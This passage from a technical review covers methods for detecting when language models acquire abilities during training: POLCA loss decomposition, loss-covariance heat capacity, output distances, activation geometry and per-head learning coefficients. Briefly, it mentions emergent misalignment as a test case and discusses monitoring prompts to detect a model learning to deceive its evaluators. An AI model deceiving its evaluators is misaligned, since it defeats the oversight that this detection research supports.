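This procedure puts each token in exactly one cluster, so it treats every token as monogenic, an assumption that Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". To make it more plausible, they kept only tokens to which the model gave a probability above 90%. They also removed tokens that completed a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, because these were common and clustered badly. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, object that keeping only confident, correct predictions biases the method heavily towards simple linguistic patterns. They argue that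 when a text could continue in several ways, at least one factor is at work for each possibility.

Cluster sizes are also an unreliable guide to how often a model uses each skill. Michaud and colleagues checked this on synthetic data with 500 known subtasks, where the frequency of the k-th most common subtask was proportional to 1/k^1.4. The cluster sizes fell off more slowly, at roughly 1/k^1.1. Because all the gradients come from one saved model, the clusters also do not show when the model learned anything.

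### Splitting a change in loss by direction

POLCA handles polygenic tokens by giving each token a separate loss curve for every direction. A direction is a way of changing all the weights together in fixed proportions.

1. **Choose the directions.** At the first of a series of checkpoints, the researchers find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, which is the top eigenvector of the Hessian. At each later checkpoint they do the same among directions perpendicular to all those already chosen.
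2. **Attribute the loss changes.** For each token and each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement along each direction.
3. **Add up the changes.** Summing them from the start of training gives the projected loss, a curve for one token along one direction.
4. **Cluster the curves.** They cluster the projected losses separately for each direction.

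Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions of high curvature because they expected these to separate different kinds of data. But weights can bounce back and forth along such directions without making progress, so the researchers discarded any direction along which the average projected loss rose over the whole of training.

The first-order formula for step 2 comes from calculus. The change in the loss on token x that results from movement along direction b, between checkpoints t and t + 1, is approximately

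⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

Here θₜ stands for the weights at checkpoint t and ∇L(x; θₜ) for the gradient of the loss on x. The first factor is the slope of that loss along b, and the second is the distance that the weights moved along b. Suppose the weights move 0.5 along b₁ and −0.2 along b₂:

| Example | Slope along b₁ | Slope along b₂ | Change from b₁ | Change from b₂ | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
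| A | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.20 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| B | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| C | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

The losses on A and B fall by nearly the same amount, so their ordinary loss curves would look alike over this interval. But movement along b₁ accounts for 91% of A's fall, and movement along b₂ accounts for 80% of B's. Example C is polygenic, and its loss falls equally from movement along each direction. Clustering by gradient would probably put C with B, because C's gradient is 16 degrees from B's and 54 degrees from A's. POLCA can group C with A along b₁ and with B along b₂.

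The slope changes as the weights move, and it may change a lot along a sharply curved direction. The researchers therefore add a second-order correction, which is half the curvature of the token's loss along b times the square of the distance moved. If the loss on A had a curvature of 0.4 along b₁, the correction would be ½ × 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.05, and the fall would shrink from 0.20 to 0.15. Computing the true curvature for every token would take too much computation, so they estimate it. They divide the change in the token's slope between the two checkpoints by the change in the average slope, then multiply the result by the curvature of the average loss.

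This estimate assumes that b is also an eigenvector of the Hessian for each individual token, which the researchers consider unlikely. But they report that the correction makes little difference to the curves, although the supporting numbers make sense only if two column headings in the paper were swapped.

The attribution covers only movement along the chosen directions. The arithmetic experiment used 50 directions in a network of 9.5 million weights, and the paper doesn't report how much of the total fall in loss they account for.

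Before clustering along a direction, the researchers drop every token whose projected loss along it rises over training. They cluster the rest with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of similar curves. HDBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, and it marks curves that fit no group as outliers, which the researchers also discard.

They then find the step at which each token's breakthrough starts, using the rule that compares the gain before and after a step, and average these steps over each cluster. A cluster counts as having a hidden breakthrough if its average comes after the ordinary loss curve has flattened.

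### A test with known skills

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a task whose skills they could label. They trained a three-layer transformer for 10,000 steps to add two three-digit numbers and monitored the 5,000 output digits of 1,250 held-out sums. The digits differ in position (thousands, hundreds, tens or ones) and in whether the model has to carry a 1 into them. In 907 + 526 = 1433, for example, it has to carry a 1 into the thousands and tens digits, but not into the hundreds or ones.

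The digit positions have clearly different loss curves, so clustering the ordinary curves largely separates the positions. Digits with and without a carry have almost the same curves, so the researchers used carrying as the test. They measured the highest share of carry digits in any cluster, which they call homogeneity. They counted only clusters whose carries were mostly into the tens or hundreds, because a carry into the thousands just means predicting 1 instead of 0.

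The researchers included Loss Change Allocation (LCA) in their comparison. LCA attributes changes in loss to individual weights. Lan and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and POLCA builds on it. In this comparison, the researchers applied LCA to the 50 weights that were largest at the end of training.

| Curves clustered | Highest carry homogeneity | Share of carry digits in that cluster (outliers excluded) | Share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
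|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0 |
| LCA | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.019 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 0.031 |
| POLCA without the second-order correction | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.355 |

When numbers are random, about 47% of tens and hundreds digits involve a carry, so grouping tokens by their ordinary loss did little better than chance. POLCA's best cluster consisted almost entirely of carries. Luck can't explain this, even though POLCA could search up to 50 directions for a good cluster. Each cluster had at least 150 tokens, and the share of carries in a random group of 150 would typically be within about four percentage points of 47%.

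However, the researchers needed the carry labels to find the best cluster. They had also tuned the clustering settings on this task and chosen Hessian directions over several alternatives because these performed best on it. The test therefore shows that POLCA's output contains a carry cluster, but not that someone without the labels would have recognised it or chosen settings that produced it.

Random directions reached a homogeneity of 0.902, so most of the improvement came simply from splitting the loss by direction. The Hessian made a much larger difference to the share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs, which was 0.355 with Hessian directions and 0.031 with random ones. The share was still 0.304 when the researchers built the Hessian directions from the checkpoints in shuffled order, so the curvature seems to matter, while the order in which the directions are chosen matters little.

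The figure of zero hidden breakthroughs for the ordinary loss follows almost directly from the definition, because the researchers set the threshold at step 1,000, where that loss flattens. LCA and random directions are fairer comparisons. If the researchers applied the dating rule as printed, without the minus sign that a falling loss needs, some of the clusters they counted may have started to improve before step 1,000.

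The rule returns a date for any curve, so some of the late dates may also be false positives. The low share for random directions suggests that ordinary noise rarely produces them, but they are still possible along sharply curved directions, where the loss is more likely to oscillate.

### Clusters in English text

For natural language, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps, and monitored 12,600 tokens at intervals of 200 steps. They started with 30 directions and discarded four along which the average projected loss rose. (The paper gives an interval of 750 steps between new directions, but that would yield fewer than 20 in a run of this length, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

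Ordinary text has no skill labels, so the researchers labeled the clusters after forming them, in two stages. In the first, a program tagged each token and the three tokens before it by word class, such as noun or punctuation. For each of the four positions, it found the smallest set of classes that covered 70% of the cluster. A label counted as simple if it needed no more than two classes. For example, a cluster in which more than 70% of the tokens followed a comma would get the label "one token after punctuation". Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label.

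The researchers then refined the labels by hand, using the most frequent tokens in each cluster and the ten examples closest to its centre. The final labels include "comma after parenthetical phrase", "starting or continuing foreign language proper noun" and the word "of". When they clustered the ordinary loss curves instead, they found only two groups, one of filler tokens that pad short texts to full length and one of the later parts of nouns that span several tokens.

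Along one direction, the projected losses of two clusters moved in opposite ways, with one falling while the other rose by a smaller amount. One cluster contained appositives, which are noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". The other contained similar noun phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list. This may reflect a trade-off, because next-token probabilities must sum to one, and a model that expects an appositive after a comma has less probability left for a list item. Averaging the two curves would hide much of the change in each.

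The English result is weaker evidence than the carry test. A direction counts toward the 22 out of 26 successes if at least one cluster along it has a simple label. The paper does not report what share of all clusters have simple labels, or how often random groups of tokens would pass the same test. Many of the published examples also concern formatting more than grammar. Five of the six directions illustrated in the paper have a cluster of repeated line breaks or filler tokens.

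The hand-made labels are also imprecise. The paper's figure labels one cluster as "from" and "the" after the first clause of a sentence, but the text describes what appears to be the same cluster as "to" and "from".

*Gradient Atoms* (2026) shows what a fuller count can look like. It decomposes training gradients into 500 components and gives each a coherence score, which is high when the texts that activate the component have similar gradients. Only five components scored above 0.5, and 457 scored below 0.1. The highest-scoring components corresponded to formulaic tasks such as short factual questions and grammar correction. The method and scoring differ from POLCA's, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they show that a few clear examples could be misleading about the rest of a decomposition.

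### Skills that the clusters can miss

On average, POLCA's filter removed 47% of the tokens along each direction in the arithmetic task and 53% in English, before HDBSCAN discarded its outliers. Kangaslahti and colleagues take this to mean that each direction is irrelevant to many tokens. That is plausible, but if a direction has no systematic effect on a token, the token's projected loss is about as likely to fall as to rise. The filter would therefore keep roughly half of the irrelevant tokens, and the clustering would have to separate them from the rest. The filter also discards tokens whose projected loss rose, which may be informative too.

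A larger gap is that POLCA misses rare skills. In the English experiment, a cluster needed at least 300 tokens, or 2.4% of those monitored, so POLCA couldn't find a skill that fewer tokens use. Michaud and colleagues' theory is that many tokens use a few common skills, and that there is a long tail of rare ones. If that is right, most of what a language model learns would be too rare for POLCA to find in a sample of this size. Monitoring more tokens would help, but it would take more computation.

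The automatic labels cover only word classes within four neighbouring tokens. A cluster that depended on a text's topic, or on a name several sentences earlier, could be coherent and still get no simple label. The researchers expect some unlabelled directions to contain interpretable skills of this kind.

Some learning may not affect the loss when it happens. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) used probes to find features that models learned before the task loss decreased. These features represented intermediate steps of a computation, and ablating individual features showed that the models needed them for the task. A method that groups tokens by falls in their loss could miss such features until the model starts using them. Here, the skill-based approach detected the change earlier.

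POLCA also leaves open whether the model uses a direction for the skill suggested by that direction's cluster of examples. Matena and Raffel tested this for their own method, which describes each prediction as a combination of components. They shifted a model's weights in a way designed to disrupt one component and checked whether the predictions that relied on it worsened most. POLCA's directions are in weight space, so a researcher could shift a trained model along the carry direction and check whether its errors were concentrated on sums with carries. Kangaslahti and colleagues do not report such a test.

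POLCA would be difficult to apply to much larger models because it needs Hessian eigenvectors and closely spaced checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest using directions that take less compute to find, since random directions gave carry clusters that were only slightly less pure. But random directions found few of the late breakthroughs that the method is meant to find.

Widely spaced checkpoints are a separate obstacle. In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers computed loss changes every 20 steps according to the paper's text, or every 5 according to its table of settings. The early public checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B are 1,000 steps apart. A breakthrough lasting a few hundred steps could fall entirely between two of them, and the slope at the first checkpoint would be a poor guide to the change in loss over such a long interval.

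## Watching losses, outputs and activations on a fixed set of examples

POLCA and the LLC both take a lot of computation. A method that takes less is to run the model on a fixed set of examples at regular intervals, compute one general statistic from the results and look for training steps where it changes sharply. Researchers have computed such statistics from a model's losses, output text and activations.

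### Losses that move together

In 2026 Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer proposed a detector that needs only the losses. They reason that a new ability affects many examples at once, whereas memorising one example affects only that example. Once training starts to build the ability, the losses on the examples that need it should begin to fluctuate together, possibly before their average has fallen noticeably. The procedure has four steps:

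1. At regular intervals, record the loss on each of N monitored examples.
2. Keep a sliding window of the most recent recordings.
3. For every pair of examples i and j, compute the covariance of their losses over the window:
 C(i, j) = average of (ℓᵢ − mean of ℓᵢ) · (ℓⱼ − mean of ℓⱼ)
4. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the N × N table C. Each eigenvector describes a pattern in which the losses move jointly, and its eigenvalue gives the size of that movement.

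Suppose two losses each alternate between 0.1 above and 0.1 below their averages. If they always rise and fall together, the eigenvalues of C are 0.02 and 0, because one pattern accounts for all the movement. If their movements are unrelated, both eigenvalues are 0.01.

Hennick and Corlouer summarise the eigenvalues λ with the spectral heat capacity, which is their variance, and the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², which is roughly the number of patterns that share the movement. The values for four monitored examples are as follows.

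| Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.43 | 1.17 |
| 7.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 9.72 | 1.17 |

The first three rows have the same total movement, and the heat capacity rises as more of it follows a single pattern. In the last row every eigenvalue is twice as large as in the third. The losses move together in exactly the same way, but the heat capacity is four times higher. The two numbers are in fact linked. If m is the average eigenvalue,

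heat capacity = m² · (N / participation ratio − 1)

So the heat capacity can rise because the losses have become more coordinated or because all of them fluctuate more. A higher learning rate could increase the fluctuations without the model gaining any new ability. Also measuring the participation ratio helps to tell the two causes apart.

Hennick and Corlouer also use the order in which the heat capacity and the participation ratio change. If the heat capacity spikes first and the participation ratio rises later, they infer that training passed through a narrow bottleneck along one direction before others became active. If the participation ratio rises first, they infer that several directions were loosening at once until one became dominant.

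The method takes little compute, since it needs only the losses on the monitored examples and a covariance matrix. Its window also follows the path that training takes, so it concentrates on directions in which the weights are moving. For the first few steps of training, when no window of recordings exists, Hennick and Corlouer use a variant that adds small random changes to the weights and computes the covariance over those changes.

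### Which transitions give warning

The name "heat capacity" and the argument that the signal should arrive early both come from physics. The state of a system is like a ball in a bowl, pushed about by random disturbances. The variance of the ball's position and the time it takes to settle after a push are both proportional to 1/h, where h is the curvature of the bowl. In a second-order phase transition, the bowl flattens gradually until the ball can roll away. When h has fallen to a quarter of its original value, the fluctuations have four times the variance and last four times as long, although the transition has not yet happened. Climate scientists and ecologists look for the same slowing down before tipping points.

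In a first-order transition, the system switches from one minimum to another when the second becomes deeper than the first. Neither minimum has to flatten beforehand, so the fluctuations may give no warning. A partial exception occurs when a small seed of the new phase has to form before the rest can follow. Detecting the seed does not forecast the transition, but it makes it possible to react before the change is complete.

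Hennick and Corlouer expect both cases in neural networks. A model may drift across a broad, flat region of the loss landscape and gradually settle into one direction as small changes reinforce each other, which resembles the second-order case. Or it may reach a narrow valley, turn to line up with the valley floor and then move quickly along it. They class this as first-order, but the losses already move together while the weights are turning. In deep linear networks, they observed the heat capacity rising before the large movement along the new direction.

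The physics is only a guide, since a network in training is not a thermodynamic system. Hennick and Corlouer also do not claim that these two mechanisms are the only ones. If some abrupt transitions lack the turning stage, a flat heat capacity doesn't rule out a sudden change soon afterwards.

### Four transitions with known dates

Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on four transitions that other researchers had already described: the stepwise learning of deep linear networks (networks without nonlinear operations, whose training mathematicians understand well), grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in a much wider range of situations. In each case they located the transition directly and compared its timing with that of the spike in heat capacity. They report that the signal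 was an early indicator in essentially every setting without tuning.

Unlike an LLC curve, each eigenvector assigns a number to every monitored example. The losses of examples with large numbers move together if the signs match and in opposite directions if they differ. When the signal spikes, a researcher can list the examples with the largest numbers, in absolute value, in the top eigenvector and look for what they have in common, much as Kangaslahti and colleagues did with their clusters. This is easier when the researcher already knows which ability is about to appear, as in all four tests.

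Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, objects that Hennick and Corlouer reported no lead time, no false-alarm rate and no comparison with a simpler rule. A test on runs that all contain a transition cannot show how often the signal would spike in a run without one. Howe's concern came from work on grokking, where another spectral measure that needed no labels had appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning but then failed a confirmation test that Howe had specified in advance. It raised alarms in new runs that never generalised, and in the others it mostly responded to changes Howe had made to the training procedure to shift when grokking occurred. This shows that a long apparent lead can come from something other than the transition, though not that the heat capacity would fail too.

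Howe's alternative relies on the fact that an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so that head's formation might predict when induction will appear. Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, and raised an alarm when the previous-token score of a first-layer head passed 0.10. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The runs raised alarms in almost the same order as they developed induction (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the median alarm came 975 steps before induction. The best possible rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it detected the change as it happened.

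Howe also trained 15 models that could not develop induction, because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None triggered an alarm. But in a second language, where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, all ten runs in which induction could not form triggered one. Requiring an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour at the same checkpoint removed these false alarms.

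Halving the learning rate also made the warning time 2.27 times longer, but across 80 runs the alarm came after about 84% of the time to the event had passed. Five new runs at a different learning rate fitted this proportion. The evidence covers only one ability in small models and comes from a preprint by a single researcher. But the four tests of the heat capacity had no comparable controls, and building these controls required knowing what induction involves.

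### Moving together is not the same as a sharp change

Another objection is that the heat capacity may not measure transitions at all. It measures whether losses move together, which could also happen while a model learns a skill gradually. One eigenvalue would then grow larger than the others, just as it would before a sudden jump.

The objection holds in a simple case where the loss on each example i falls in a straight line throughout the window, with slope sᵢ. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j is then v · sᵢ · sⱼ, where v is the variance of the recording times. The covariance table has only one eigenvalue above zero, v · Σsᵢ², so its participation ratio is 1. Steady learning with no transition therefore produces the most coordinated result possible.

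If every loss falls half as fast, the eigenvalue is a quarter as large and the heat capacity a sixteenth as large. A fast change therefore still gives a much higher peak than a slow one, but no natural threshold separates them, so the researcher has to choose one. Subtracting each example's trend within the window would remove this effect and leave only the fluctuations, which the physical argument is about, but it would also discard the clearest sign that a change is under way.

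This matters more for using the peaks as stage boundaries than for detecting new abilities, whether gradual or sudden, because a peak may fall in the middle of a long, steady improvement.

The opposite error is also possible, because examples of the same skill may improve at different times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the probability of the correct token jumped abruptly for individual examples of a copying task, but at different steps for different examples. To check whether the examples relied on the same mechanism, the researchers identified the 16 attention heads that mattered most for each one. Two examples shared between 2 and 10 of these heads, depending on the model. Where the overlap was large, the examples seemed to use much the same mechanism but started using it at different times. If their jumps fall in separate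 windows, their losses will not move together in either window, and the covariance may show only a series of small changes.

### Distances between output distributions

Arnold and colleagues apply their distance between pooled outputs to the text that a model writes in response to fixed prompts. Let p(x) be the average probability of the text x in the pool of L checkpoints before a candidate step, and q(x) its average probability in the pool after it. The distance they use most, which they call the linear dissimilarity, works out to

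D = ½ · Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x))

with the sum over all possible texts x. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no text in common. Nobody can list every possible text, so the researchers sample texts from the model at each checkpoint. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so they can calculate how likely each sampled text is before and after the candidate step and average the results.

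Because the formula squares the difference, D is much larger for a sudden change than for the same change in small steps. Suppose a model can give only two answers, and the probability of the first falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If this happens between two neighbouring checkpoints, D is 0.19 with L = 1. If it happens in four equal steps, D is between 0.01 and 0.02 at each step. This distance therefore distinguishes sharp changes from gradual ones better than the raw loss covariance does, although its value depends on the checkpoint spacing.

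Arnold and colleagues first tried the method on finished models, varying a number in the prompt instead of the training step. With the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?", the distance had a clear peak at T = 42 for an instruction-tuned Mistral model but no peak for the corresponding base model. When the prompt was only a number, all the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021. The researchers traced this peak to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It encodes numbers below 2021 as one token and larger ones as two, so the peak did not reflect what the models knew about numbers.

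They then compared checkpoints of Pythia from every 1,000 training steps, sampling 1,536 texts of ten tokens for each prompt and checkpoint. They used two sets of prompts, 20 excerpts from web pages and seven very short ones such as "I", "You" and an empty prompt. To measure how quickly the weights were changing, they also sorted each layer's attention weights into a histogram with 10,000 bins and applied the same distance to the histograms.

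With L = 6, the outputs for both sets of prompts changed most at the start of training and again at around step 80,000. The weight histograms also changed fastest at the start, with later peaks at about 20,000 steps in layer 5, 40,000 in layer 3, and 50,000 and 80,000 in layer 4. The researchers interpret the initial peaks as the period of fastest learning. They say only that the later output peak is potentially related to the change in layer 4. One match in timing is weak evidence for a link, because any of four later peaks across several layers could have matched. No identified ability explains either change.

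With L = 1, the short prompts had further peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, the output changed severely at a single checkpoint and then returned almost to what it had been. The researchers confirmed this by checking that the checkpoints on either side were similar to each other. They do not count these peaks as transitions between two lasting kinds of behaviour, and leave open whether the peaks are connected to the changes in the weights, three of which fell at about the same steps.

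With L = 6, such outliers almost vanish. A single checkpoint whose outputs had nothing in common with those of its neighbours would raise D to only 1/11, whereas with L = 1 it would raise D to 1. However, a real change lasting only a few checkpoints would also nearly disappear.

The method uses only the probabilities of output text, so it works without access to the weights. For the same reason, it cannot detect when a model replaces one mechanism with another that gives the same answers.

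### Word statistics in a small model

General statistics of a model's text can also be much simpler than a distance between distributions. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports experiments on a transformer with 3.6 million weights that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The model was trained with five random seeds for 600 steps and generated 30,000 characters at each checkpoint. A generated word counted as correct if it occurred anywhere in the training text.

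Several measures changed between about steps 230 and 250, while the loss curves stayed smooth. The number of different incorrect words peaked near step 250 and then fell sharply. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The word "you" became common as the fragments "y" and "yo" declined.

The paper relies most on the index of dispersion, a more technical measure. The researchers divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each and divided the variance of this count by its mean. They expected a value of 1 if correct words occurred independently and a lower value if they were spaced more regularly than chance. The index for correct words began near 1 and ended well below it, while the index for incorrect words did the reverse. The researchers interpret this as a reorganisation of the model.

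However, a simpler explanation accounts for most of this flip. Each window has only 21 words, so if words are correct independently of one another, the number of correct words follows a binomial distribution, for which the index is 1 − p, where p is the share of correct words. As p rises from 10% to 90%, the index falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones. The flip would therefore happen in any model that goes from mostly wrong words to mostly right ones, even without any change in their spacing. The two curves are also not independent evidence, since every additional correct word in a window means one fewer incorrect word. The second measure, the distance of the counts from a Poisson distribution, has the same problem.

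The changes in vocabulary and word length don't depend on this calculation. But the paper reports using greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable character. A small, smooth shift in probabilities can then change the text abruptly when a different character becomes the most probable, so the suddenness may come partly from how the researchers generated the text. They acknowledge that other decoding methods might move the transition, and that they have not connected the word statistics to any change inside the model. Measuring the probability of whole words, without sampling, would better test whether the change is sudden.

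### The geometry of activations

A model's activations can change while its output stays the same, so several groups have looked for general signs of learning in the activations. They commonly run the model on a fixed set of texts, take the activations at the last token of each text and compute their covariance. The covariance matrix has one row for each activation dimension instead of one for each example, but its eigenvalues can be summarised in similar ways.

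One summary is the effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions the activations use. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after each is divided by their total. Four equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 4, while 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.4. Another summary is how quickly the eigenvalues shrink when sorted from largest to smallest. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i^α, a larger α means that a few dimensions dominate.

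In 2025 researchers followed both measures through the training of the OLMo and Pythia models and found two long phases after a short warm-up. In the first, "entropy-seeking" phase, the activations spread over more dimensions as the models' memorisation of n-grams from their training data peaked. In the second, "compression-seeking" phase, the activations became concentrated along the leading dimensions, and the models improved markedly on tests of other tasks.

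The same measures also changed in later training. Fine-tuning on example answers or human preferences made the geometry more entropy-seeking, while reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check made it more compression-seeking.

These phases connect a general statistic to a change in behaviour, which the output distances for Pythia mostly do not. But the connection is only that two slow trends happen at the same time. Many things improve over a long stretch of training, and a turning point in the effective rank doesn't show which of them caused it, or whether any did. The same problem appears at a finer scale in the dimension estimate that Chen and colleagues tracked in BERT. Without the grammar scores, nobody could have told from its turning points that the model was learning grammar.

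### What the monitored examples leave out

All these detectors depend on which inputs the researcher chooses. Hennick concedes this about the loss covariance and considers it true of any interpretable method for finding transitions, since nobody can detect a change in behaviour without observing the behaviour. A random sample of the data usually covers everything the model learns in small experiments, but not in a large language model. Hennick compares choosing the inputs to choosing a basis in quantum chemistry, which is the limited set of functions used to describe a molecule. With a poor basis, chemists can entirely miss the breaking of a chemical bond.

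Including a few relevant examples may not be enough. Suppose that each monitored loss has independent noise with variance v, and that k of the N examples also share a fluctuation with variance u because they need the same new skill. With W recordings in the window, a standard result in random-matrix theory implies that the shared pattern stands out from the noise only if

k · u > v · √(N / W)

With 1,000 examples, 100 recordings and a shared fluctuation with a tenth of the noise variance, at least 32 examples (3.2%) must require the skill. With 10,000 examples, the minimum falls to about 1%. Successive recordings of a real loss are not independent, so the actual minimum is probably higher. A random sample would therefore miss rare skills, as POLCA does, and enlarging the sample lowers the minimum percentage only slowly.

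Choosing examples that exercise a particular skill would make a signal easier to find, but the researcher has to name the skill first. A researcher worried that a model might learn to deceive its evaluators could monitor prompts about blackmail or about whether the model is being tested, but wouldn't know whether those prompts covered other forms of deception. Monitoring such a set is close to using a skill-based measure, although it doesn't require correct answers or an explanation of the mechanism.

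Arnold and colleagues suggest monitoring many prompts on different topics automatically, without designing a score for each. This would widen coverage but also produce more false alarms. If each of 1,000 prompts had a 1% chance of a spurious peak at a given checkpoint, about ten would have one at each checkpoint. A researcher would need control runs like Howe's, or repeated runs with different seeds, to decide which peaks to investigate.

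## Structures found without looking for them

A detector that needs no named skill is most useful when it finds something nobody had thought to measure. Hoogland and colleagues' search for stages did this once, leading them to normalisation weights that had gone to zero. Later researchers found clearer cases in the same two-layer language model by restricting the local learning coefficient (LLC) to single attention heads and particular kinds of text.

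### The LLC of one attention head

An LLC curve for a whole network does not show which part of it is changing. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, restricted the LLC in two ways. (This study is separate from the work on token learning times by Wang, Yang and colleagues.) The weight-refined LLC lets only the weights of one component vary, such as those of a single head, and holds all the others at their checkpoint values. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen body of text instead of the training mix. A combined version does both:

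λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂( vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ), as ε shrinks to zero

Here V is the set of weights that may vary, q′ is the chosen text, and vol(ε) is the volume of nearby settings of V whose loss on q′ is within ε of the checkpoint's. This is the same λ as before, because if the volume is proportional to ε^λ, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), and the logarithm recovers λ. The LLC is therefore the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose excess loss is half as large. For the bowl w₁² + w₂², where λ = 1, this is one bit.

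The estimator is almost the same and has the same weaknesses at checkpoints that are not at a minimum, but the sampler moves only the weights in V and computes its losses on text from q′. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the values are accurate, but they have reason to trust the order, meaning that a head with a higher estimate is more complex.

### Sorting heads by their curves

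To find out whether the refined curves meant anything, Wang and colleagues first classified the model's 16 heads without them. For each head, they replaced its output with its average value and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most in a sample of the training data. A program then checked each token against a list of patterns, in a fixed order:

- induction patterns
- paired constructions, such as brackets, quotation marks and "neither … nor"
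- skip n-grams, which are common sequences with a gap, such as "prevent … from"
- ordinary n-grams

The researchers classified each head by the type that explained most of its tokens, and inspected the remainder by hand. The first layer had two previous-token heads, one head that attends almost entirely to the current token, and five "multigram" heads, which memorised common sequences with or without gaps. The second layer had two induction heads and six multigram heads, two of which specialised in paired constructions.

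They then gave a standard clustering algorithm only the refined LLC curves, measured on the training mix and on computer code. With three clusters in the first layer and two in the second, the groups matched the head types exactly. There are 168 ways to divide the first-layer heads into groups of these sizes and 28 ways to divide the second-layer heads, so a random assignment would match both layers exactly about 1 time in 4,700.

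That figure overstates the evidence, because the researchers chose the number of clusters by looking at the curves. The usual indices did not work well with only eight curves per layer. The result supports the claim that heads with different functions develop differently, but someone who did not know the head types might have grouped them differently. With four clusters in the second layer, the two heads for paired constructions fell into the same cluster, which makes sense, but the remaining four multigram heads split into two pairs that the classification did not clearly explain.

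The final refined LLC of a multigram head correlated with the number of different sequences it had memorised (r² = 0.78 across five heads in the first layer and 0.81 across six in the second). In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, had lower final values than the multigram heads.

The researchers also scored each head by how much the loss rose after ablating it, and these scores separated several of the same types with less computation. The total curvature of the loss, computed for each head, separated some types in the first layer but was noisier and less clear in the second.

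### Two induction heads with different histories

Researchers already knew that this model had two induction heads, which form during stage LM4. Wang and colleagues label them 1:6 and 1:7, giving the layer and then the head, both counted from zero. Their refined LLCs on the training mix were almost identical at the end of training, but on code, head 1:6 had a much higher value than head 1:7. This suggested that head 1:6 had specialised in repeated patterns that are common in code.

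To test this, they ablated each head and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. The tokens that depended on head 1:6 involved more punctuation and special characters. The code curves also peaked several thousand steps later for head 1:6 than for head 1:7. These peaks matched the times when each head began to improve the in-context learning score with the other ablated.

The whole-model LLC had merged these events into one stage, so the new information is finer detail about a known circuit. It also doesn't apply to every run, because two of the four models trained with different random seeds developed only one induction head.

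### The multigram circuit

The multigram circuit is the clearest case of a new mechanism, although prior expectations partly guided the search for it. Earlier work had shown that a single head can predict a three-token sequence with a gap, but longer or nested sequences might require heads in both layers to work together. Wang and colleagues knew that the two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model until around LM3, so they expected any coordination between layers to begin then. They also suspected that it would displace simpler sequences the heads had already memorised.

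To look for this displacement, they trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the data. The loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two-layer model's next-token probabilities were from the one-layer model's. The resulting LLC estimates how much of a head's complexity is used for predictions that a one-layer model could also make.

Early in training, these curves resembled the ordinary curves, but from around LM3 they fell relative to the ordinary curves for all heads. The researchers could explain the largest declines, in the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, because these heads had started by predicting simple sequences and later took on other jobs. They had not expected the same decline in the first-layer multigram heads, because ablations indicated these heads predicted multigrams throughout training. The curve suggested their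 role had changed, and the researchers ran three further tests to examine how.

1. **Ablation at two checkpoints.** At step 8,500, removing head 0:7 mainly affected the completion of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". At step 50,000 it affected closing brackets and quotation marks, the speciality of head 1:5 in the layer above. Some sequences also moved between layers. Head 0:0 initially predicted "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago", and head 1:0 had taken this over by the end.
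2. **Path patching.** The researchers ablated the first-layer multigram heads, saved the output that head 1:5 then produced, and inserted this output into an otherwise normal run. Any damage must therefore pass through head 1:5. On artificial sentences with a quotation inside parentheses, the loss on the closing marks rose, starting at about the time the change of role was due. On simple parentheses, the procedure did some harm during LM4 but little by the end of training.
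3. **Composition scores.** These use only the weights. They measure how far a later head, in deciding where to attend, reads from the directions in which an earlier head writes:

 score = ‖M · W‖ / (‖M‖ · ‖W‖)

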